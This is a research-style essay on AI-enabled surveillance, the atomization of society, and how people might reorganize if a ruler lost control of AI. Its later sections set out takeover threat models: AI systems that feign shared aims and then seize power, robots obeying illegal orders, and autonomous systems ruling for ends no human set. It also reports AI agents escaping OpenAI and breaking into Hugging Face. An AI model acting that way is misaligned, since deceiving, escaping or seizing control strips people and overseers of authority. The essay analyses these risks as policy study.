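Because informers were scarce, the Stasi had to choose whom to watch. Recording everyone would remove the need to choose. The private circle of three or four people survived totalitarian rule better than any other form of association, partly because no security service had enough informers to cover every such circle. If every phone, television and door lock recorded conversations, the smallest circle would be no safer than the largest. Friends could leave their phones at home, but several phones going unused at the same time might also attract attention.

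The Stasi needed staff to transcribe its tapes, which limited how many flats it could bug. Software can now transcribe and summarize speech cheaply, so this limit is disappearing. But no known state records and analyzes most private conversation, and we can only guess how that would affect friendship.

### Arrest before the first meeting

Governments have already used digital surveillance to find organizers early. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that because people hide their hatred of the government, a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly discontented citizens has to keep everyone fairly content with welfare and public services. Surveillance helps the police find the committed few, and arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

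Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Xu compared changes in repression between counties with the system and counties without it.

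About 40 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, finished the first phase of the surveillance system by 2005. Their counties then spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than other counties did, depending on the statistical model. This spending was on top of the cost of the system, most of which the central government paid.

For the second phase, Xu used a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, with 4,531 usable detentions between 2006 and 2017. About 82 percent were for political offences such as speech, association and spreading information. Counties that piloted the cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average was 0.13. The two groups had followed nearly identical trends before the cameras arrived.

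Across all 660 pilot counties, the increase is only about 60 detentions a year. The list omits unreported cases, so the true number may be much higher, but it is still tiny beside the mass arrests of 1937. That fits Xu's theory that a few early arrests make mass repression unnecessary.

By 2017 the gap between pilot and other counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police had already arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but the data cannot show which. The difference matters for rebuilding, because in the first case a town has lost its organizers, while in the second it still has them but they have become careful.

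*To Repress or to Co-opt?* measures arrests, which don't show whether the technology prevents unrest. Police departments buy facial recognition after protests, so places with more of it also tend to have more unrest, and a simple comparison would mislead. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses the weather to get around this problem.

Economists matched 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China, taken from news reports between 2014 and 2020, to police contracts with facial-recognition firms. Unrest in one quarter led to more purchases in the next. They then used 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, to predict when a place was likely to see unrest. Finally, they checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI.

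An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by about half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference. This is the closest thing to a test of whether recording matters without analysis. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought did not reduce the effect either, so better-run local governments probably do not explain the reduction.

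Although the weather was random, police purchases of AI were not, so places that bought more may have differed in ways the economists could not see. In their simplest model, the estimate of a quarter is statistically significant only by a loose standard. They also say that China's stability does not yet rest mainly on AI. Neither they nor Xu counted clubs, unions or friendships, and a city with fewer protests may have just as many of these.

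Finding organizers before they act is also harder than recognizing faces in a crowd. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are planning an independent union, and a system flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. The police have a list of about 10,000 people, fewer than one in a hundred of whom is an organizer. Arresting everyone on the list would provoke the anger that targeted repression is meant to avoid. To avoid that, somebody has to check the names. An AI system that could do this by reading each person's messages would make early arrest far more practical.

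Such arrests could also prevent people from learning to organize. The Jewish resisters whom Finkel studied could learn from their mistakes, but people arrested before their first meeting would have little chance to do so. This is an untested inference from a very different setting.

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that constant monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risks. People who stop noticing the cameras are easier to arrest but not necessarily more atomized.

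### Does surveillance still need people?

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argued that China's surveillance depends more on the Communist Party's organization and extensive human labour than on advanced technology. He estimated that informants make up roughly one percent of the population, about the same share as in East Germany.

During fieldwork in Shaanxi province in 2023, Guo (2024, *Under Watchful Eyes*) found neighbourhood agents with red armbands or vests who patrolled streets, recorded who moved in and out, and regularly visited people the government considered a threat. Local governments hire these agents without making them formal employees. In many neighbourhoods, each agent starts the month with ten points. They lose one point for missing a required visit and two to five for failing to stop a complaint from turning into collective action.

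In a statistical analysis, Guo found that agents and cameras both reduced protests, but only having more agents made residents' complaints less likely to grow into unrest. An agent knows what people on a street are worried about, and can promise one resident that the office will look into a problem while warning another about the consequences.

*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), a summary from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, describes Han Zhang's argument that facial recognition and social media monitoring produce information that local police and neighbourhood workers have to act on. Governments used to have little way of checking that they did, but digital tracking could also be used to monitor these police and workers. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes digital technology and grassroots organizations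 merging into one system.

Pei's finding therefore seems to hold for the Chinese systems that researchers have studied, but the balance between human labour and technology is shifting. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that desk officers made up a larger share of the new recruits. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including a policing platform in China and Sfera, a Russian facial-recognition system. They describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, based on earlier research rather than their own measurements. They also found that the people who operate such systems often fail to carry out the checks that human oversight requires.

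Most of this evidence concerns cameras, databases and facial recognition, so it does not show whether software could replace the agent who talks a resident out of a petition. Current AI can hold such a conversation, and might do so with every resident at once, but it is not known whether people would find it as reassuring or as frightening as a person at the door.

Replacing human agents with AI would have mixed effects on association. A neighbourhood would lose somebody residents fear, but also somebody who might warn a friend or look away, and who knows every household, down to which old man lives alone and which family has a diabetic child. Syria's services kept running partly because many of Assad's civil servants stayed at work, and an automated state would employ fewer such people.

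### A ruler who needs fewer people

Opponents of communist rule had power partly because the regimes needed them. Solidarity's strikers could stop the shipyards, armed police in Leipzig let the marchers through, and Romania's army changed sides. If machines built the ships, patrolled the streets and ran the offices, strikes and refusals would harm a ruler much less.

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an opinion essay in Georgetown Security Studies Review, compares AI to oil wealth. A government funded by oil needs few workers, so it can pay for its police and buy off its citizens without a large independent middle class. The essay predicts that AI will have a similar effect by replacing office workers, weakening unions and concentrating wealth.

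Some indirect evidence suggests that surveillance reduces what a government feels it must give its people. In Xu's study of the Golden Shield Project, spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in counties that had finished the first phase. The shortfall in welfare, farming and education together was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so the counties had not simply moved the money to security. This supports the theory that a ruler who can identify opponents has less reason to please everyone else.

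The results for the second phase are less convincing. Camera pilot counties had about 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected, but they also grew about 5 percent less grain. Street cameras are unlikely to affect a harvest, and Xu treats the drop in grain as a sign of reduced support for farmers. The pilot counties might also have been turning into towns faster than the others.

People who lose their jobs also lose a place to meet. Stalin's government feared independent unions but needed workers, so it brought thousands of people together in each factory, where they shared a canteen, an employer and often the same complaints. A ruler who did not need people's labour would have little reason to gather them.

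*Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, is the best-known study of what happens when work disappears. It describes an Austrian village after its textile factory closed and left most families without work. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and most clubs lost members. Unemployment had made people withdraw, although nothing stopped them from meeting.

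Marienthal was also a very poor village, whereas a state with productive machines could pay people a comfortable income. Poverty, boredom and the loss of a shared workplace may have different effects, which cannot be separated using evidence from one village. Oil wealth does not always atomize people. Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil, yet Kuwaiti men have long discussed politics at regular evening gatherings called *diwaniyas*. The claim that automation would atomize a society is plausible but largely untested.

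### Advice and company from a machine

People may also draw apart without any pressure from the state. Someone who would once have asked a neighbour how to bleed a radiator can now ask a chatbot, and may never learn the neighbour's name. Small favours like this create the loose ties that an atomized society lacks.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study from November 2026 of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Around 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship.

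People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companions affect people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12 percent of Poles with one. In most countries, a middling rating was the most common.

*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion. These children are starting to use AI at about the age when communist youth leagues taught children what it meant to belong to an organization.

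In an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). Among adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice, more than half found it more helpful than friends or family, according to a poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 2026).

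These surveys do not show that AI is replacing friendship, and Gallup's 93 percent figure suggests that most young people have both. But the surveys mostly cover close relationships, which totalitarian rule damaged less than ties between acquaintances. They could miss a young person who has two good friends and an AI adviser but nobody to call about a broken water main.

Gallup found that young people who had no trusted adult outside their family were especially likely to have no friendships of any kind, in person or online, even after the researchers accounted for country, age and relationship with their parents. Such adults are often coaches, teachers or youth leaders, so the finding may reflect how much organizations contribute to friendship. Alternatively, sociable children may find both friends and mentors more easily.

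Under a totalitarian ruler, an AI companion might relieve what Arendt called loneliness while leaving people isolated, with nobody to act with, and contented people may have less reason to look for allies. The ruler could also control the companion. The Stasi had to find an informer whom the target trusted, but a person who confides in a state-run companion gives information to the state directly. The companion could also suggest staying at home on the day of a march. Nobody has documented a state using companions in this way at scale, but the technology to do so already exists.

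### Would people still trust one another?

The main counter-argument is that a state using AI does not need people to inform on their friends. Cameras and software might deter opposition without leaving the lasting mistrust that informers did.

Xu's 2023 study is the most direct test. In March 2019, 539 students at two Chinese universities filled in a paper questionnaire that told a story about a university that forced students out of a new dormitory into a worse one and refused to refund the price difference. The students in the story wanted to petition the education ministry. Some respondents then read that the university used informers to identify those taking part, others that it used digital surveillance, and the rest that it did not know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 respondents who answered the same questions before and after reading this last detail.

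| Outcome, compared with no surveillance | Informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in others in the same hall (0 to 10, average 6.1) | Down 1.4 | Down 0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0 to 10, average 5.2) | Down 1.4 | No clear effect |
| Share of other students they expected to join in (average 43.7 percent) | Down 17.9 points | Down 15.8 points |
| Own willingness to join in (1 to 4, average 2.3) | No clear effect | Down 0.28 |

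Digital surveillance cut trust by about 10 percent and informers cut it by about 23 percent, but both made students expect far fewer others to take part. Xu's analysis suggests that this expectation, rather than lower trust, reduced their willingness to join. Granovetter's model predicts the same thing.

Students who read about digital surveillance were less willing to complain online, but no less willing to complain to fellow students in person. This is evidence against the fear that devices would silence even small groups, although the surveillance in the story did not include microphones in the dormitory.

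A real event produced a similar pattern. After explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015, online surveillance and censorship in China increased about tenfold. Xu compared people who answered a national survey just before the explosions with those who answered just after. The second group had less confidence that they could speak freely or petition the government, but did not trust other people any less.

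Both tests measured short-term reactions, so neither shows what twenty years of surveillance would do. The students answered minutes after reading a story about a housing dispute. Chen and Zhan also argue that digital monitoring works partly because people start to watch one another, which could bring back some of the suspicion that informers caused.

Cameras may even make people readier to deal with strangers. One person told Guo that, without cameras, you might hesitate to help an old person who has fallen, in case they accuse you of causing the fall. A camera can prove what happened, so helping feels safe. But the helper is relying on the camera at least as much as on the stranger. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi called this assurance and distinguished it from trust, which people need when nothing guarantees good behaviour. If the cameras failed, people who had depended on them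 might have little experience of judging strangers.

Surveillance records could also do harm later, if they were opened. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, note that authoritarian governments conceal much of their digital control and that propaganda makes it seem normal. East Germans learned from the Stasi's files who had informed on them. The archive of a state that recorded everyone would name no informers, but it would show what each person's friends had said in private. Opening it might damage friendships that the surveillance had not harmed.

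If the experiment is a good guide, people under digital surveillance would trust one another more than East Germans did but would be just as reluctant to act together. That reluctance might be easier to overcome than suspicion of neighbours, which can outlast a regime by decades. In Bucharest, the jeering at Ceaușescu's rally changed what people expected of one another in an afternoon.

### Rule without compulsory meetings

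Compulsory membership under communism, especially in childhood, seems to have put people off organizations. A state that could watch people without assembling them might drop the youth leagues and the Sunday "voluntary work," and its citizens would then have no bad memories of compulsory meetings.

If an AI-run state banned independent groups and created none of its own, its people would also have few memories of meetings of any kind. This combination of policies would be new. Authoritarian rulers left people some independent groups in which to learn how to run one. People in the AI-run state might be willing to join a club but not know how to start one. Their inexperience would probably be easier to remedy than a dislike of joining, though no country's history shows how long that would take.

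Rulers might keep mass organizations in any case. China and North Korea have kept their neighbourhood organizations. Besides collecting information, compulsory meetings make people repeat the official line and watch everyone else repeat it.

### AI tools for organizers

AI could also make organizing easier by helping beginners with the tasks that put them off. A tenants' group with no lawyer or accountant could use it to draft a charter, translate notices, keep the accounts and summarize meetings for members who missed them.

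Beraja and colleagues cite studies from many countries in which social media and other communication technology helped protest movements, which gives some grounds for hope. But Xu observes that the internet did not cause the widespread collapse of dictatorships that early enthusiasts expected, partly because governments learned to use it too.

Whether AI would favour citizens or rulers depends largely on who controls it. A banned group could write its newsletter in private with a model that runs offline on a laptop, whereas a chatbot on a government server would pass the draft to the police. A regime that ruled through pervasive AI would probably control independent models strictly, so they would be hardest to get where people most needed them.

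The volunteers in Ukraine and the members of Solidarity learned to organize by arguing over money, persuading reluctant colleagues and recovering from mistakes. A group that uses software to keep its accounts, write its minutes and settle its quarrels may achieve more in its first year, but its members will have learned less about doing these things themselves.

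## Could such a population reorganize if its ruler lost control of the AI?

Taking over a dictatorship requires winning over or deceiving fewer people than taking over a democracy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks this would also be true for an AI system. If he is right, rulers are more likely to lose control of AI in the states whose people are least prepared to recover from it. Those people's options would then depend on whether the AI systems stopped working, kept ruling, or failed only in some places.

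### One person to manipulate

In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and non-governmental organizations. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual." He draws on human precedents, telling Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

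In this argument, associations help protect a democracy because companies, voluntary groups and private individuals make many decisions without asking the capital, so whoever captures the government does not control everything. Courts, newspapers and voters can also correct the government's mistakes. A totalitarian state lacks both protections. If its new planning system starts sending grain to the wrong province, a local official may keep quiet because criticizing the leader's favourite project is dangerous.

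The argument rests on analogy, since no AI is known to have manipulated a ruler in this way. Democracies could also lose their advantage if their institutions relied on the same model, because one fault could then affect a court, a ministry and a newspaper at once. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 percent of business use of language models through direct software connections.

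Forethought describes how a ruler might come to depend on an AI workforce that obeys one person, instead of on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In one of its scenarios, a government in a crisis with a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. After seizing power, the ruler could replace even close allies with machines.

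The ruler would have to trust that the AI's training had worked. Forethought warns that plotters might unknowingly rely on AI systems that only appeared to share their aims. Their coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. *Algorithmic A-Legality* adds that a state cannot jail or frighten an AI agent, and that an agent's loyalty would only be simulated. A dictator who suspects a general can arrest him and promote his deputy, but he may have no replacement for a single AI system that runs the army, the police and the ministries.

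### Would a dictator take the risk?

By Harari's own argument, rulers who fear powerful subordinates should also fear AI, so they may refuse to give it much power. China's leaders show some signs of this fear. In September 2026 The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power. However, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes an article Chen published that month as a warning that advanced American models could harm Chinese infrastructure, so he may fear foreign AI more than China's own.

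Chinese regulators have also planned for the possibility that AI in general could escape control. In a 2024 safety framework, they said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Under guidelines issued in May 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from misbehaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over their decisions.

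The army is cautious too, at least officially. According to the South China Morning Post, Chinese military researchers gave an AI commander supreme authority in large simulated wars but confined it to a laboratory, in keeping with the rule that "the Party commands the gun." Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the army's newspaper for phrases stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI. The number of articles with such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number about AI rose more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. These counts record the official position, and Lim does not treat them as evidence of what officers believe.

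Xi Jinping's actions point the other way. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two senior generals, which left only Xi and a career discipline officer on the commission that commands the armed forces. Lim attributes both the purges and the army's embrace of AI to the same distrust of commanders. Varma (2026) reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that in late July Xi told the army to make more use of unmanned and intelligent technology. A ruler who fears his generals more than he fears AI may give their work to AI.

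*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions step by step, predicts that states will also automate because their rivals do and because software is cheaper than officials. AI systems that stay under control don't build their own power bases or have convictions that lead them to challenge authority, but it is uncertain whether they will stay under control.

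A dictator's fear of subordinates will therefore probably slow automation in some areas more than in others. A cautious dictator might automate street surveillance and pension payments long before giving AI command of the army. Soldiers could then still change sides if the dictator lost control of the AI, and the population's prospects would be closer to those of Romanians in 1989.

### Three outcomes

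Suppose, though, that a ruler has automated most of the state and then loses control of the systems. They might stop working, keep running the police and the food supply for ends no human set, or fail in some districts or services while still following orders in others. One outcome could lead to another. For example, engineers trying to switch off a system that had escaped control might also bring down the power grid.

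The table compares what people could use to reorganize in each case. Its entries are inferred from earlier collapses and studies of surveillance, because no country has experienced any of these events.

| What people need | The systems stop | The systems keep ruling | The systems fail in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Could recover fast once people see others act | People still expect others to stay at home | Recovers first where the systems have failed |
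| Organizations | Few, but free to form | Few, and new ones risk discovery | Can form in the gaps |
| Leaders | Few human officials, many out of practice | Arrested early, or in hiding | Some officials and engineers still at work |
| Communications | Possibly dead, but nobody is listening | Working, but monitored | Patchy |
| Time | Days before water and food run short | Longer, while supplies last | Depends on what fails first |

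### If the systems stop

This outcome most resembles the state collapses in Syria, Iraq and Cambodia. Patrol robots would stand still, pension payments would stop and nobody would guard the warehouses. People would be free to meet, as Syrians were in December 2024.

People might not know that the ruler had lost control. Residents of Damascus could see that the police stations were empty, but a disabled camera looks the same as a working one. Careful people would wait until others had met openly without being punished. After that, expectations could change quickly, as they did at Ceaușescu's last rally. In the experiment with Chinese students, digital surveillance harmed trust less than informers did, so distrust would probably not be the main obstacle in this case unless people had also spent years informing on one another.

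Finding organizations and leaders would be harder. An automated state would have few officials, and those who remained might be out of practice. Chin and colleagues describe three randomized trials in which researchers gave people an AI assistant to work on problems with, then withdrew it without warning. In a test on fractions, these people solved 57 percent of the problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had one.

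Losing a skill can be harmless. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and few need to, since they can buy matches. The loss matters when they can no longer buy them. Solving fractions is very different from running a water treatment plant, so the trials cannot show how badly plant staff would cope. But an operator who has watched software adjust the chlorine for ten years will probably be slower at doing it by hand.

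Telephones and payment systems might run on the same AI and fail with it. People can organize without them for a while. When Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones in late January 2011, protesters still filled the streets, but they knew which squares and mosques to go to. A population with no customary meeting places would also have to work out where to gather.

People would have the least time to respond if the ruler lost control of the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* compares such a collapse to the 2008 financial crisis, when people who had not caused the damage paid for it, and predicts that people's capacity to respond "will have been greatly reduced." The article relies on legal and political argument, not measurements, but the historical cases point the same way. Neighbours would probably share food and guard their streets within days. A national government would take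 much longer to form, and the people best placed to form one would be exiles, former insiders and armed groups, as in Syria, Iraq and Romania.

### If the systems keep ruling

An AI system can pursue the wrong goal for years while appearing to work. Chin and colleagues recount that between 2013 and 2019, software in the Netherlands discriminated in flagging welfare applicants as high-risk, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Dutch officials could still withdraw the software, and journalists and members of parliament pursued the scandal until the government resigned. A population under totalitarian rule would have no independent press or parliament to pursue such a scandal.

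*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a more extreme version, a state that works only to preserve itself and treats people as threats or inconveniences. Such a state might still deliver food and catch burglars. It might also write laws that nobody could understand without an AI to explain them.

The comparison with 1989 and 2024 fails for a ruler with autonomous drones, which Human Rights Watch (2012) warned would give a dictator "an army that will never refuse an order." The report listed rulers and plotters who failed because troops would not fire on the public, including the Soviet coup plotters of 1991, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt. It added that even Assad's troops must have a breaking point, which they reached in 2024.

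If the ruler lost control, the machines would not be following anyone's orders, so people would have nobody to persuade. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that human security forces limit a government because they can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow it. Machines might not do either of these things.

Even under human rulers, enforcement already depends somewhat less on police officers, who can choose to let people go. Harari told Spotmedia that Iran uses facial recognition to find women driving without a headscarf and may confiscate their cars.

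People would still need organization to end this kind of rule. They might have to cut power to data centres or occupy control rooms in many cities at once, which strangers acting separately could hardly manage. They would also lose the services those systems ran. A city that disables the system running its pumps needs people who can run the pumps by the next morning, or the sick and elderly may die.

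But organization might not be nearly enough. Kadivar's long campaigns took place under regimes that left people some room to organize, and a system that read every message could find organizers sooner than any secret police. The outcome would depend heavily on how much the machines still needed human labour. If people still repaired the power lines or made spare parts, a strike could disrupt the machines, though Forethought expects AI workers to replace strikers eventually.

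Two other things could help people reorganize. First, an AI with its own ends might ignore groups that a dictator would ban. Stalin's government objected to chess played for its own sake, but an AI that has escaped control may have no reason to. It would, however, have reason to watch engineers who met to discuss shutting it down. Second, help could come from abroad, as it did in every state collapse examined earlier. But Forethought points out that a country far ahead in AI might come to dominate all the others, and then exiles would have nowhere to organize.

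A population in this position probably could not free itself by organizing alone. Its organizations might matter more if a technical fault, foreign intervention or conflict between AI systems weakened the machines first, because people would then have to act before the chance passed.

### If the systems fail in parts

The losses of control that made news in 2026 were partial. In July, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the break-in, according to The Straits Times. One set of systems had escaped while another still did what its users asked. Chin and colleagues make the more general point that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another.

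How widely a fault spread would depend on how many kinds of AI system the state used. Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. That variety would also make it less likely that all the systems failed together, but a dictator who wanted one obedient system would have reason to avoid it.

A partial failure would resemble Syria during its war more than Syria after it. If the cameras and patrols failed in one province, people there could hold meetings and learn to run schools and clinics, as Syrians did in areas that Assad lost. People elsewhere might hear about it and reconsider what was possible. The state would also need engineers and local officials to work around the faults, which would give more people practice in running things.

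The ruler might regain control of the AI and use its recordings to find everyone who had attended a meeting. Armed groups could also seize the parts of the system that still worked. A militia that controlled a city's door locks and ration accounts could decide who ate, which is more power than it would get from stopping lorries at roadblocks.

Even so, these people would have the best chance of the three. Part of the state would still function, and they could start small and learn from mistakes. Success would depend on having enough time before the failure spread or the ruler regained control.

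### What a head start is worth

Surviving groups would matter because a movement that starts larger can reach a given size sooner. If a movement doubles at a steady rate, the time it needs is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target size ÷ starting size). Growing from 100 people to a million takes about 13.3 doublings, while starting with 10,000 people takes only 6.6.

| How often the movement doubles | From 100 people to a million | From 10,000 people to a million |
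|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | About 6 months | About 3 months |
| Every month | About 13 months | Under 7 months |
| Every three months | About 3 years and 4 months | About 1 year and 8 months |

These rates are assumptions, though the fastest has some basis. The crowds in Leipzig more than quadrupled in four weeks in the autumn of 1989, doubling roughly every two weeks. Demonstrators are easier to find than members, so a lasting organization would probably grow more slowly. Real movements also don't double steadily for a year, and a group of 100 may dissolve.

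The hundredfold head start saves 6.6 doublings at any growth rate, so it saves more time when a movement grows slowly. It may save only a few months where people are angry and free to talk, as Poles were in the autumn of 1980, but it could save years where people hesitate to join anything.

In a single town, a delay of a few weeks could be decisive. Suppose the town of 20,000 from the start of this report needs 200 people to guard its food and keep the water running. Half a dozen friends who doubled their number every week would take about five weeks to gather them. A fire brigade, a parish and a union branch that could together bring 100 people would need one week at the same rate. Most of the town would probably survive a week of improvised water supplies, but five weeks could bring an epidemic.

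Arrests can slow, stop or reverse a movement's growth. If a movement doubled each month but the police then arrested 40 percent of its members, it would grow by only a fifth each month. It would take a little over four years to grow from 100 people to a million, and just over two years from 10,000. If the police arrested half the members each month, the movement would never grow, whatever its size at the start. If they arrested 60 percent, a movement of 10,000 would shrink to 100 in under two years.

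A head start is therefore valuable to a movement when the AI systems have stopped, or when they have partly failed and the police are too slow to keep up. If the systems can find half of the movement's members every month, a head start only gives the movement more time.

### Disasters, engineers and memories

People often organize quickly after a disaster, including people who belonged to no organization beforehand. Turkish families dug out their neighbours after the 1999 earthquake, Syrians formed local councils within days, and most Ukrainians helped in some way after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. These cases are good evidence that an atomized population would not stay passive. But if an AI system ran a whole country and stopped, there would be no unaffected region to send aid.

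Existing ties also make a difference in disasters. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich compared two neighbourhoods of Kobe, Japan, after the earthquake of 1995. In Mano, which had a long history of local activism, residents formed bucket brigades and put out fires. In Mikura, where residents had fewer ties, people watched their homes burn. One pair of neighbourhoods proves little, but it suggests that people often improvise better when they have worked together before.

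A second reason for hope is that engineers and officials know one another through their work, and a regime cannot remove those ties by banning associations. The people who run a power grid, for example, need to talk about it every day. Soviet managers protected colleagues during the purges, and Syria's civil servants kept services going after Assad fell.

Rule through pervasive AI could weaken these ties by taking over the work. If software runs the grid, two engineers at neighbouring stations may never need to speak. Some evidence suggests the effect depends on how people use the software. Chin and colleagues cite research on management consultants who worked with AI. Those who used it for chosen tasks and relied on their own judgement got better at their jobs, while those who handed over most of the thinking gained no new skills. A state that kept its engineers in charge and had them run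 the plant by hand from time to time would keep more of them as possible leaders. Ties among officials also carry a risk, as in Romania, where insiders used theirs to take power.

Memories may also outlast a regime. Traditions from before communism probably helped some Eastern European countries recover after about 45 years of it. Someone who was 20 when a regime banned independent groups would be 65 after 45 years and could teach grandchildren how to run a meeting. After 70 years that person would be 90, if still alive. This loss of living memory fits the especially low membership in independent groups in the oldest Soviet republics, though those republics also differed in other ways.

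If an AI-run regime outlived its founder by several generations, fewer people would remember anything else. The objection about memory is therefore strong if control is lost within the first few decades and much weaker after that. Later generations could still learn to form associations by trying, and by reading about them if books survived.

### Which associations are worth protecting?

Organizations that exist before a loss of control may help much more than ones people build afterwards. Several kinds stand out as the most helpful, but the record is thin and favours groups that survived, since historians know less about those that failed.

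Groups that meet in person at a fixed place and time are useful even when few people belong to them. The prayers at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig brought together people who had no other organization, and Sadr's followers in Iraq were able to begin relief work almost at once because they had mosques. After a stoppage, cautious people could see at such places whether anyone else was willing to come out.

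Volunteer fire brigades, water cooperatives, associations of nurses or electricians, and farmers' groups that store seed would all help in the weeks after a stoppage, because their members already know the equipment. They would help more if they could work without the state's AI, using paper membership lists and hand tools they had practiced with regularly. No study has tested whether such groups would cope better with a loss of control, but people in the fractions trial did lose the ability to work unaided.

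Unions and similar bodies, whose members elect their leaders and learn to refuse demands from above, proved valuable in Poland. Unions protect people less if machines do their members' work, so they would matter most in the trades that keep the machines running.

Young people need groups that they join by choice, and a state youth league would be a poor substitute. Communism seems to have put people off joining groups mainly if they lived under it as children, so scout troops, sports clubs and school councils may shape the habits of a whole generation.

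Groups that draw members from different communities could make people less likely to fall back on their own sect when violence begins, as many Iraqis and Syrians did. But they might not prevent a takeover, because in Germany both mixed and narrow clubs helped the Nazi Party grow. Regular elections, open accounts and more than one group in each town would make it harder for a single faction to take over all the groups, although no one has tested these safeguards in a state collapse.

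Finally, the people who took power after the fall of Saddam, Assad and the Khmer Rouge had organized beyond the old regime's reach. Associations abroad can keep records, train people and raise money when no domestic group can. They work best with partners inside the country, since returning exiles can push local groups aside, as some did in Syria. A North Korean nurses' association in Seoul could draw on people who have escaped to the South, but it would need help from nurses who stayed behind.
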